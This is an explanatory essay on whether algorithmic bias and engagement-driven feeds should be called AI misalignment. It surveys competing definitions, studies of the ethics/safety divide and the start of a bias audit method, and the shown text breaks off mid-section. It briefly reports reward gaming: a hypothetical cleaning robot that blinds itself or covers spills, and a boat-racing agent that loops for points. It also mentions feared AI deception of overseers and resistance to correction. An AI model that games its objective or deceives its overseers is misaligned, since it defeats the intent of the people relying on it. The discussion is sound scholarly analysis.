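# Whether algorithmic bias and recommender harms count as misalignment

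## Where the claim comes from and who disputes it

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what it is supposed to pursue. The term comes from AI safety researchers, who study hazardous behavior by capable systems and have long worried about a very capable machine whose makers got its goal slightly wrong. Some writers now apply it to software that has been in ordinary use for years, such as loan-scoring programs that reject applicants from one group more often than they should and social media feeds that fill up with whatever people click on.

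Many scholars in AI ethics, the community centered on present injustice and accountability, think the word "misalignment" can make a company's choice look like a technical fault. Some alignment researchers think this use of the word extends the name of their own problem to every complaint about software. Some people belong to both communities. The dispute has practical consequences because incident coders must pick a category for these harms. Relabeling, which means describing as misalignment a harm that people already know as bias, discrimination or addictive design, also affects whom they expect to fix it.

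### Classifiers, feeds and proxies

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories or scores them, for instance on the chance that a loan applicant will repay. Engineers build one from past cases rather than writing its rules by hand. They label each case with the outcome the program should predict, then run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its predictions stop getting closer to the labels. Gabriel and Ghazavi note in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) that image recognition, disease diagnosis and job recommendation all use this method. Label choice is the decision about which recorded outcome to predict. It is easy to overlook because the records often have one convenient column, which people use without noticing that they chose it. Algorithmic bias occurs when a program's outputs put a group at a systematic and unjustified disadvantage.

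A recommender system, or feed, selects and orders items such as posts, videos or products for each user. A common design estimates how likely the user is to click on, comment on, share or keep watching each candidate item, then puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. These actions, as recorded by the system, are called engagement.

A system's objective is the quantity that engineers train or set it to maximize or predict. For the loan program, it is a close match to recorded repayments; for the feed, it may be expected engagement. The objective is rarely what anyone ultimately cares about. A computer can't measure whether an evening was well spent, so engineers use a proxy, a measurable quantity such as minutes watched that stands in for what matters.

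*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to show how a proxy goes wrong. The robot's designers want a clean office, so they reward it for an environment free of messes. It can earn the reward by mopping the floor, but also by disabling its own vision so that it finds no messes, or by covering a spill with something opaque. In the last two cases, a robot with no defect scores very well on the measure while the office stays dirty.

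They also describe a less dramatic failure, which matters at least as much for loans and feeds. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because its objective leaves out something people care about. The robot has not gamed its objective. A feed that ranks by clicks is arguably closer to the vase example than to the blinded robot, though "misalignment" tends to bring the blinded robot to mind.

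"Pursue" is a figure of speech when applied to such systems, since a loan scorer has no desires. Saying that it pursues accurate predictions of repayment means only that a training procedure kept the settings that predicted repayment well and discarded the rest.

### How bias and feeds came under the word

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, discussed ordinary software alongside superhuman machines before most of the current dispute. Both men are early theorists of AI as a threat to human survival, yet the chapter opens with the example of a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues, alleging discrimination. The final section discusses AIs more intelligent than humans and how to make sure they use their intelligence for good. Covering both cases in one chapter does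 little to show that they are the same kind of problem, though. A reader can agree that the mortgage program and the superhuman machine both raise ethical questions but deny that they go wrong in the same way.

By 2016 the two concerns had begun to compete for attention. Shortly after helping to organize a series of White House workshops on the future of AI, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that autonomous systems were already at work in hospitals and courtrooms, with no agreed methods to assess their sustained effects on people. According to the more sharply worded summary above the article in *Nature*, fears about AI's future impacts distract researchers from the real risks of deployed systems. Crawford and Calo's examples include crime prediction from historical data, which may drive overpolicing of marginalized communities, and low-income loan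 seekers who never learn why a lender rejected them. They asked for "social-systems analysis", the study of a technology's effects in its social, cultural and political setting, which is different from asking an engineer for a better objective.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out a few months earlier in the same year and became a founding technical agenda for the safety side. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they distinguish it from their own subject, accidents, which they call "another class of problem". Citing the paper as authority for calling bias misalignment therefore conflicts with its introduction.

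The later definitions in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" fit the claim better. The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had a certain objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorts the causes by where the design process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may have known the right one but been unable to check the system against it often enough. Or the written objective was fine, and the trouble came from insufficient or poorly curated training data or from a model too simple for the job. A hiring program that learned from skewed records clearly fits that last description. The definition excludes harms that the designer foresaw and accepted, and ethics scholars suspect that many harms are of that kind.

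Recommender feeds fit the 2016 scheme less well than classifiers do. Amodei and colleagues judged that software that only advises people, with speech systems as their example, can usually do less damage than machines that act on the world directly, such as those that run industrial processes. Taken at face value, that judgment makes feeds a low priority. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tests three of the five original problems against real use cases to look for what the framework leaves out.

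The word reached a wider public through two books. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell warned that people may, "perhaps inadvertently, imbue machines with objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own", a line that Gabriel and Ghazavi quote. Russell gave feeds that select content to maximize clicks as a present-day example of a system with the wrong objective. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) covered both biased risk scores for criminal defendants and reward-seeking game-playing programs under that title.

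Gabriel and Ghazavi gave bias the name "social value misalignment". They list language software that linked types of job to gender stereotypes, racially biased recommendations on parole and in predictive policing, and facial analysis and healthcare systems that performed worse for women and for non-white people. They argue that these technologies are not aligned with key values such as fairness, "or with what we as a society want them to do".

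That definition does not require a proxy. If a lender orders a program that treats one district harshly and gets exactly that, the system is socially misaligned even though it contains no measurement error. A little surprisingly, they also use bias to show what AI shares with older technologies. They ask whether AI is special among technologies, answer that in many ways it is not, and offer algorithmic bias as the machine-learning form of a much older problem. Their older example is the low bridges that Robert Moses designed for New York, which limited public transport from poorer and mostly non-white neighborhoods to more affluent public spaces. They attribute AI's distinctive problems to opacity and to systems that make decisions with some autonomy. So they give good reason to group a biased classifier with the bridges, but whether it also belongs with a superhuman machine remains to be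 argued.

### The argument in four premises

People who call a biased classifier or an engagement-ranked feed misaligned tend to rely on something like the bridging argument below. It is a reconstruction, with numbered premises so that each can be assessed separately.

1. The system optimizes a proxy.
2. The proxy departs from what people want.
3. The departure causes the harm.
4. This is the same failure that researchers fear from advanced AI.

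The argument about feeds is that engineers rank posts by expected engagement because they cannot measure whether a post did the reader any good. People click on things they later wish they had skipped, so a post can get high engagement without benefiting the reader. The ranking promotes such posts, which leaves readers worse off than they would be under a better measure. By the same argument, a far more powerful system whose target is wrong in a similarly small way would cause similar but much greater harm.

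Premises 1 to 3 support the modest conclusion that the harm is misalignment in the broad sense, meaning a gap between what the system pursues and what it is supposed to pursue. An incident coder may need nothing more. Premise 4 matters to readers who want to learn about future systems from present ones, or who want the urgency of one problem to carry over to the other. Much of the dispute comes from people who defend the modest conclusion and then speak as though they had established the stronger one, which requires premise 4.

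Premise 1 is true of nearly every trained system, including those that work well. A spam filter, for example, also optimizes a proxy. The premise alone therefore does little to support the claim.

The word "people" in premise 2 is open to dispute, because the feed's owner, its users, its advertisers and the public may want different things. Many alignment researchers prefer a narrow sense of alignment, called intent alignment, in which a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its designer or operator wants. In that sense, a company that wanted engagement and got it has an aligned feed.

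Premise 3 is a causal claim that people often skip. A classifier can disadvantage a group because engineers chose a bad label, or because they had little data on that group even though the label was good. It can also produce accurate scores that an official then uses badly. A rough test is to replace the proxy with a better measure of what matters, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the harm shrinks. If the harm stays the same size, the proxy was not the cause, even if it was a bad proxy.

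Premise 4 depends on what "same" means. A loan scorer and a superhuman agent with a badly specified goal can both fit the sentence "it optimized the wrong thing", but so can a thermostat in the wrong room, so sharing that description shows little. The claim becomes interesting if the loan scorer and the agent also share a mechanism, so that a remedy for one would help with the other. Critics on the alignment side can reply that part of what they fear is a system that deceives its overseers or resists correction, and loan scorers do neither.

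### How far apart the two communities are

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, tried to measure how often ethics and safety researchers take up each other's arguments. They assembled about 3,550 papers, roughly half from each field. The ethics half consists of the complete proceedings since 2018 of the field's two largest conferences, AIES and FAccT. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted entirely to it, so for that half they extended an earlier dataset with papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. A language model then scored each paper on how seriously it engages with the other field and how far it integrates that field's concerns. Papers fall into four modes, depending on whether they score high or low on each measure.

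| Mode | What it looks like | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No substantive treatment of the other field | about 3,370 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | A polite place for the other field's concerns, with no real contact | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | Open disagreement plus work on shared problems | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
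| Radical confrontation | Rejection of the other field's framing | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Overall, 3,370 of the papers (95.4%) are disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a refusal to engage, but a low score doesn't show whether researchers refused to engage or were writing about something else. A researcher fixing a fairness metric has no particular reason to discuss rogue AI. In addition, 21% of ethics papers and 34% of safety papers mention the other field in passing but still count as disengaged.

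Confrontation is more than four times as common among ethics papers. The difference is statistically solid, though it is based on 26 papers versus 6. Confrontational papers argue, for example, that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, or that talk of future catastrophe hides harms that present systems have already caused.

The result most relevant to the word "misalignment" concerns the papers' subject matter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the remedies they address. Among disengaged papers, about 10% deal with normative and moral reasoning and about 10% with reward modeling, the technique of learning a system's goals from human judgments. The figures are 31% and 25% among bridging papers, and 31% and 38% among confronting papers. Coexistence papers hardly differ from disengaged ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh interpret this as showing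 that the fields engage each other most directly on value alignment, whether they cooperate or clash. A bridging paper typically applies a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should embody. A confronting paper objects to this approach, for instance by doubting that anyone can combine plural and contested values into a single target. The fields also engage each other on catastrophic risk and how to frame it, a theme in about 44% of bridging papers and 44% of confronting ones. None of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confronting ones deals with robustness and adversarial resilience, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers.

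Ethics researchers may recognize a smaller pattern in the same data. Papers in the three rarer modes raise discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (42% to 50%, against 35%) but work on fairness remedies less often (18% to 25%, against 30%). The individual differences are not statistically significant after correction, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

The reliability of the counts depends on the language model that scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of its classifications by hand, covering all 172 papers it had first placed in a rare mode and 100 drawn at random from those it had classed as disengaged. Their initial agreement with the model was rather low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and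 revised their own scores where the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures no longer measure independent agreement, though the revision was a sensible way to clean up the dataset.

The check on the disengaged papers is also thin. If the model misclassified only 2% of them, that would be about 67 papers, more than the entire bridging group, and a sample of 100 could easily miss an error rate that low. It seems safest to treat 59 as an order of magnitude. The collection also omits blog posts and forums, where much of the alignment debate happens, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside "sociotechnical AI safety", a movement to bring social science into safety work that probably includes bridging papers. The March 2026 version counts 3,550 papers and mainly maps their topics. The counts of bridging and confronting papers come from a later revision, which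 gives the total as 3,555 in its discussion of limits.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to filter the results, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. In their network of authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations are between two safety authors or two ethics authors. Five co-authorship steps connect 16.9% of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

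Roytburg and Miller report in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Their results table shows that the 5% are authors, not papers, and that they sit on 88.1% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still sat on 86.4%. Nearly all of that concentration would appear in any co-authorship network with a few very prolific people, so it is weak evidence of a rift.

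The two groups in the study overlap, since 51% of authors with two or more papers have work that matches both keyword lists. The safety list includes "value misalignment" and "goal misalignment", so a fairness researcher who began to call bias "value misalignment" could move from the ethics group to the mixed one without changing methods or collaborators. Because the study measures distance partly by vocabulary, it cannot settle whether shared vocabulary would bring the groups closer.

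Both studies start from a division into two fields, which Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) reject in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. They describe the familiar camps only as stereotypes that operate in public debate. People disagree about whether machines will soon do most paid work, whether the power of AI companies is antidemocratic and how risky open models are, and their positions do not line up along one axis. Security specialists, open-source developers, regulators, investors and people in the majority world have views that fit neither stereotype. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly concede this by calling their own two-way split an assumption that is useful in practice. The objection does not make the counts wrong, but it does mean that "ethics researchers reject the word" and "safety researchers accept it" are poor summaries of what has been measured.

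Bristow and colleagues also object to the word "misalignment", which they find euphemistic for a biased automated decision that affects someone's job prospects, credit score or criminal record. Yet their glossary defines alignment as the degree to which an AI system does what we want it to do, with "what we want" left open to dispute. By that definition, it is nearly self-evident that a biased hiring tool is misaligned. Their objection is to the word's effect on readers, so someone could accept that the word is accurate and still choose not to use it.

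## Choosing whom and what the system should be aligned with

A hypothetical local news app ranks posts by how many comments each is likely to get. The owner wants advertising revenue and told the engineers to maximize comments because they keep people on the page. Revenue rose. The app's users want useful posts, such as those about road closures and school places, and say so when asked. But they comment mostly on quarrels, so quarrels fill their screens. The town as a whole wants civil debate about its planning decisions and now gets less of it.

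Two researchers could accept all of this and still disagree about whether the feed is misaligned. A definition of alignment has to specify whose wishes count, and whether to count the wishes people state, the ones they act on, or the ones they would have after some thought. These two choices largely determine whether the feed counts as misaligned.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

In the best-known definition of intent alignment, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. An AI can meet this definition and still be mistaken about what the operator wants. Suppose an assistant buys apples for her employer because she believes he likes them, when in fact he prefers oranges. She is aligned with him in this sense, because she was trying to get him what he wanted. Better information would make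 her a better assistant without making her more aligned. The definition does not address whether the operator should want what he wants.

Christiano deliberately defined alignment this narrowly to give one technical problem he considered urgent its own name. Other alignment researchers objected that the narrow definition implies that what it leaves out, such as helping people understand their own values, matters less. He agreed that a definition shouldn't implicitly set priorities, but he still wanted a separate name for the problem.

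The definition fits the news app badly because a ranking program can't recognize its owner or try to please him. Christiano doubted that the word means much for systems of very low ability, and he warned against equating what a trained system is trying to do with what its training optimized. Strictly speaking, then, intent alignment can't be used to judge the app. People who apply it to feeds anyway tend to read "is trying to" as "was built to, and does", and on that reading the app is aligned.

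Researchers also disagree about whether the system should be aligned with its operator or with someone else. Christiano has sometimes named the designer instead. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes an interview in which Nick Bostrom spoke of what "the people building them are seeking to achieve", and replies that these people are private companies, most notably OpenAI and Anthropic. In the news app, the designers and operators all work for the owner, so the choice makes no difference. If a town council bought the same app to get its notices read, the choice would matter a good deal, because the firm that built it wanted comments and the council didn't.

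### From instructions to values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it should, and a normative part, which values to encode. For the normative part he compares several possible goals, starting with one person and one agent. The agent could do:

- what I instruct it to do (instructions);
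- what I intend it to do (expressed intentions);
- what my behavior reveals I prefer (revealed preferences);
- what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed (informed preferences);
- what is good for me (interests);
- what moral principles require of it (values).

Instructions fail when the agent takes them literally. In Gabriel's example, a program trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Aligning the agent with intentions avoids that problem, but people can intend foolish or harmful things. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, lists Gabriel's definitions along with problems with using preferences. People prefer some things that harm them, and they have preferences about how other people should behave. Their preferences also adapt to circumstances, so someone with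 few options may stop wanting what she can't have.

For feeds, the important difference is between revealed and informed preferences. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), existing efforts to align AI rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, but a consensus is emerging that this isn't enough. People also click on things they later regret, so a feed ranked by engagement can closely match its users' revealed preferences while going against what they would choose on reflection.

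Gabriel and Ghazavi apply the term "social value misalignment" to biased systems. The term extends the question of alignment from one person to everyone concerned. They argue that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, so a system that satisfies them may still do wrong. To be socially aligned, a system has to embody principles widely endorsed by the people whose lives it affects.

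Under that condition, anyone who accuses a system of social value misalignment must show that such a principle exists. This is easy for a loan program that marks people down for their race, since few would defend the practice openly. It is harder for the news app, because nearly everyone in the town may favor civil debate in general, yet they may disagree over whether an angry post about a landlord is abuse or an overdue complaint.

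### Principals and agents

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent, as an employer does to an employee. The principal can rarely write a contract that covers every situation, so the agent may satisfy the contract and still let the principal down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behavior, as an incomplete contract of this kind. The paper attributes the alignment problem to differences between the specified reward function and what the relevant humans actually value. It counts the designer, the user and others affected by the system's behavior as relevant.

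Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, define the principal more narrowly, as "the user on whose behalf the agent acts". In their mathematical model, resources are limited and the principal's utility depends on *L* attributes of the world, but the reward function refers only to a smaller number, *J*, of them. They derive the necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing such an incomplete reward indefinitely leads to arbitrarily low overall utility. They also show that the outcome can improve if the principal can revise the reward over time, or if the reward can refer to the full state of the world.

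The app roughly illustrates how leaving things out of a reward can cause harm. Its screen has a fixed number of slots, so a post about a quarrel can take the place of one about a road closure, and the reward doesn't account for this loss. It is less clear whose loss this is. The app's user, in the everyday sense, is the person reading it, but the app arguably ranks posts on the owner's behalf. If the owner is the principal and cares only about revenue, the reward leaves out very little of what the principal wants.

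The philosopher Travis LaCroix builds this ambiguity into his definition. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) writes that a value alignment problem can arise whenever a human principal delegates a task to an AI agent and either the agent's objective function is misaligned with the principal's true objective or there are informational asymmetries between them. The principal may be the user, the designer, the company or an individual whom the system affects. LaCroix (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, presents bias, fairness and opacity as instances of a single structural problem.

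LaCroix describes three axes along which alignment can go wrong. The objectives axis covers proxies that miss the real goal, the information axis covers what principals can't observe or verify about the system, and the principals axis covers conflicts among the people concerned. He uses predictive policing to show how they interact. Biased arrest records are a poor proxy, they also hide the problem from the people relying on them, and the communities most affected have the least chance to correct the model.

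The unusual clause about information comes from economics, where a principal and an agent with identical incentives can still get a bad result if the principal can't see what the agent is doing. For LaCroix, a system with a perfect objective may likewise fail to be aligned because nobody can monitor its outputs. Nyrup (2026), in the review *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, doubts that the analogy is very close. A dishonest employee knows more about her own conduct than her employer does, whereas an AI system may have no access to information about its own behavior. Nyrup also points out that the structural definition identifies a class of problems without directly defining misalignment. It works better as a guide to where to look for problems than as a test of whether a system is aligned.

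### The news app under each definition

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. Direct alignment concerns whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns the system's effects on larger groups or society, including externalities, or harms to outsiders. The table applies these two definitions and the earlier ones to the app.

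| Definition | Whose wishes count | Is the app misaligned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | The operator | No, or no verdict | The owner got the revenue he wanted, but a ranking program may not "try" to do anything |
| Instructions | The owner | No | He asked for comments and got them |
| Expressed intentions | The owner | No | He meant revenue to rise, and it rose |
| Revealed preferences | The users | No | They comment on quarrels |
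| Informed preferences | The users | Yes | On reflection they want useful posts |
| Interests | The users | Yes, if useful posts do them more good | The ranking pushes useful posts down |
| Social value misalignment | Everyone affected | Yes, if the town widely endorses a standard of civil debate | The ranking works against that standard |
| Specified reward versus human values | Designer, users and others affected | Yes | The reward leaves out usefulness and civility |
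| Reward that omits part of the principal's utility | "The user" | Yes if that means the reader, no if it means the owner | The omissions hurt the reader and hardly touch the owner |
| Structural definition | Any of these people | Yes, along the principals axis | The app serves the owner at the others' expense |
| Direct alignment | The operator | No | The owner's goal is met |
| Social alignment | Society | Yes | The town bears a cost that the owner doesn't pay |

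Whether a system counts as misaligned depends on both whose preferences matter and which kind of preferences matter. An app can match its users' revealed preferences and still be misaligned with their informed preferences.

The choice of definition matters most when a system harms other people while giving its owner exactly what he wanted. If advertisers disliked the quarrels and left, the app's revenue would fall even as comments kept climbing. The app would then be misaligned with the owner's intentions too, and the narrow and wide definitions would mostly agree. Similarly, if a loan program gives low scores to reliable borrowers in one district, the lender loses good customers and the borrowers lose their loans, so both have grounds to call it misaligned.

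The distinction also affects how people try to fix the problem. Korinek and Balwit argue that direct alignment problems call for more robust implementation, whereas social alignment problems typically come from conflicts between individual and group goals and so need governance to mediate them. More accurate comment predictions, for example, would not help the town.

### Aimability and goalcraft

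In the forum post *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, Roko proposes replacing "alignment" with two terms. Aimability means creating AI systems that do what their creator, developer, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. Goalcraft means creating goals for AI systems that we ultimately think lead to the best outcomes. Respondents to Roko's Twitter polls split about evenly between these two meanings of "alignment". The polls were informal, but the definitions above suggest that the split is real.

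Roko compares the two problems to designing a good car engine and deciding where to drive. These tasks are mostly independent, and a field that combined them under one name would confuse everybody. Roko also argues that without a word for choosing goals, researchers drift toward aimability, where they can improve a metric and publish a paper.

In these terms, aimability succeeded in the news app and goalcraft failed. Bias can be a failure of either kind. One lender wants to know who will repay, but the engineers train the program on a record that understates repayment in one district. The program then turns away reliable borrowers there, which nobody intended, so aimability failed. Another lender knows that its program turns away these borrowers and is content with that, so goalcraft failed. Because the program and the rejected applicants could be the same in both cases, nobody could tell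 the cases apart by inspecting the program alone.

The proposal depends on the claim that people can work on either half without knowing much about the other. Gabriel had already questioned a similar claim, which he calls the "simple thesis," that researchers can solve the technical problem first and "load" whatever values they like later. He points to reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This method suits moral theories that also maximize something, such as utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. It is less clear how to make it respect rights, which a larger total can't override. Gabriel concludes only that the methods may influence which values people can encode, which casts doubt on the simple thesis but doesn't refute it.

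For feeds, the connection between choosing a goal and building a system to pursue it is more mundane. Engineers can remove forbidden posts before the ranking starts, so a fixed rule isn't especially hard to impose. But the ranking itself needs a proxy, so an owner who sincerely wanted civil debate might still settle for the number of comments. His choice of goal would then depend partly on what the system can measure.

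The separation is still useful, mainly because it makes people say which half they mean. Christiano has another reason to keep decisions about a system's behavior separate from the technical problem. He worries that anger at companies' content policies will turn people against alignment itself. But the separation doesn't settle whom the system should serve. Roko's definition of aimability lists the creator, developer, owner and user as alternatives, and in the news app the owner and the users want different things.

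### Whether the wide definitions take in too much

If a system is misaligned whenever it does something that society doesn't want, then "misaligned" means "harmful", with the added implication that an engineer should fix the system. The term would then apply to a debt collector's program that calls people relentlessly, even if it works perfectly, and to a guided weapon that hits exactly the house its operators chose.

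Nyrup, who warmly recommends LaCroix's book, makes this objection with a case from outside the software. Suppose a child dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips, though she never used any technology made from them. Her death is a grave injustice, but it is hard to see the benefit of describing it as a problem of delegating tasks to an AI system. Part of the injustice is that she had no place in the delegation. Nyrup suggests keeping "the value alignment problem" for the objectives axis and treating the rest as other problems of delegation. Bias would mostly still count as a value alignment problem, because LaCroix's book treats it under objectives. The news app would count only if its readers or the town were considered principals.

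Defenders of the wide definitions can reply that the narrow one also has an embarrassing consequence. If a swindler builds a feed that finds gullible people and shows them fake investments, the narrow definition counts the feed as aligned because it does what he wants. Roko complains that most people simply hear "aligned" as "good". This confusion can influence practical decisions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's language models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed its training method was value-aligned, a claim no one had independently evaluated.

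The reply weakens the narrow view less than it first appears to. Someone who holds that view can say that an aligned system is like a car with good steering, and that the police should deal with anyone who uses the car to flee a crime. That position is consistent, but anyone who takes it has to stop using "aligned" as a recommendation, because customers and the public can no longer tell from the word whether the system will treat them well.

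The overbreadth objection is stronger against some wide definitions than others. It applies most to LaCroix's clause about information, because hardly anyone can fully inspect the software they rely on, and so almost every delegation to an AI system meets the condition. The objection's strength also depends heavily on how high the standard for alignment is. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which aims at the correct or best scheme. Every real feed is misaligned when measured against the best possible feed, but some could meet a minimal standard.

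LaCroix recommends asking whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Naming the party makes the claim more informative, as when we say the news app is "misaligned with what its readers want on reflection". But if naming a party were enough, every system would be misaligned with somebody, as a burglar alarm is with burglars. We also need a way to decide which wishes count. The test from Gabriel and Ghazavi is one way to do this, and it excludes the burglars' wishes because few people would endorse a principle that protects burglary. The gap also has to lie in what the system pursues. The mining case doesn't meet that condition, because the child would still have died even if the software on the chips had had an ideal objective.

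With both limits in place, "misaligned" is narrower than "harmful". Under the wide usage, the accurate weapon is still misaligned if the people affected widely reject what its operators use it for. Many alignment researchers would call that misuse, so the two usages conflict in this case. No definition of alignment settles whether the wide usage also excuses the owner, because that is a question about responsibility.

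### Why a safety problem need not be misalignment

Some writers first classify work against bias as AI safety research, then conclude that bias is misalignment. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives the best argument for the first step. On its Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Algorithmic bias causes such harms, so work against it is safety research.

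Harding and Kirk-Giannini know that many safety researchers don't use the term "AI safety" this way. Some reserve it for catastrophic risks from future systems, and others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore argue about which concept would be best to have. They say a good concept should explain why the field's central projects belong together and help reduce harm.

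On the first count, they argue that most technical safety work is experiments on present systems and has no deep connection to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in their training data. A definition restricted to catastrophes would separate these two problems despite their shared cause. A definition restricted to engineering would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, which almost everyone regards as central to the field.

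Their argument on the second count is weaker. They compare imagined research communities and find that one organized around the Safety Conception would reduce harm best because it would rank projects by how much they are expected to reduce harm, but they stipulate that ranking. A real community with such a broad purpose might divide its money among too many projects or fund whatever is fashionable. They answer the worry that work on catastrophic risks would lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority and would have to compete on merit. They also suspect that it has no more merit than other work, which many safety researchers dispute.

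The Safety Conception is broad, but it excludes research whose main aim isn't to reduce harm, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out much work on power and legitimacy, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on building systems that help people flourish. Someone can therefore study a biased lending classifier without doing safety research, for instance by asking what the lender owes the applicants it rejected.

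The argument so far gives no reason to call bias misalignment, even if a reader accepts all of it. The Safety Conception sorts research by its aim, whereas misalignment is one way a system can fail. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's survey of the field lists alignment alongside work on attacks that fool a model, on detecting unusual inputs and on the environmental impact of training. If a criminal gets bomb instructions from a model built to answer every question, the harm is plainly a safety problem, but the model did what its designers and its user wanted. Misalignment can also be harmless, as with the boat in CoastRunners, which had the wrong objective but hurt nobody. An incident coder can therefore file a biased classifier under safety immediately and decide whether it is misaligned once someone has examined its objective.

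### How researchers use the word now

Two reviews from 2026 suggest that published research offers little help in choosing a definition. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not identify whose values the system should follow. Only 29 of the papers reported how many people had rated the model's answers.

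The figure for preferences partly reflects how they chose the papers. They started with four influential works on training AI systems from human feedback and collected papers that cite them, so work based on preference ratings was likely to dominate. Some judgments were also hard to make consistently. Pairs of annotators agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.22, and 86% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences, with a kappa of 0.47. The percentages of papers are imprecise, but the gap they show is too wide to come from coding errors alone.

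*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews research on language processing, where "alignment" often means making a system's behavior socially desirable. The researchers filtered 37,260 abstracts published between 2022 and 2025 by keyword, then by topic and finally by hand, which left 281 papers. When annotators labeled what each paper was trying to align, the most common label was "underspecified".

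Bias is already an established topic in this literature. In their topic analysis, Dönmez and Falenska classified 45 of the 281 papers as treating alignment as measuring and reducing bias, compared with 75 on optimizing for preferences and 32 on safety constraints. Researchers in the first group who call a biased model misaligned are following ordinary usage in their field, not drawing an analogy with superhuman machines. Dönmez and Falenska kept only papers with a social focus, so their counts don't indicate how common this usage is elsewhere.

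They also describe "alignment" as a catch-all for objectives ranging from user engagement to social acceptability. The news app would therefore count as aligned in one paper and misaligned in another, and each could be correct by its own standards. They propose stating the behavior at issue, the norm it should meet, and the people whose judgment sets that norm. For the app, that would mean replacing "the feed is misaligned" with something like "the feed ranks posts by expected comments, which conflicts with what its readers say they want to see".

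## Testing whether a biased classifier had the wrong objective

A classifier can treat a group unfairly without having the wrong objective. It may predict the right quantity poorly for that group, or predict it well while the unfairness comes from somewhere else. A rejected applicant sees only the decision, so they can't tell these situations apart. An auditor with the scores and some records about the people scored often can, by training the same program on a better label and checking whether the bias shrinks.

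Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, describe an audit of this kind for hospitals and insurers. The part that matters for misalignment comes down to four steps:

1. Find out which recorded outcome the classifier predicts.
2. Find out what people decide with the score, and write down what an ideal score would tell them.
3. Sort people into bands by score and compare the ideal quantity across groups within each band. People with the same score should have the same need, whatever their race.
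4. Retrain the classifier on a label closer to the ideal, keep the data, inputs and method the same, and repeat the comparison.

Step 1 can require some investigation. In the playbook's worked example, staff say their "risk engine" predicts risk, but the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts next year's medical spending.

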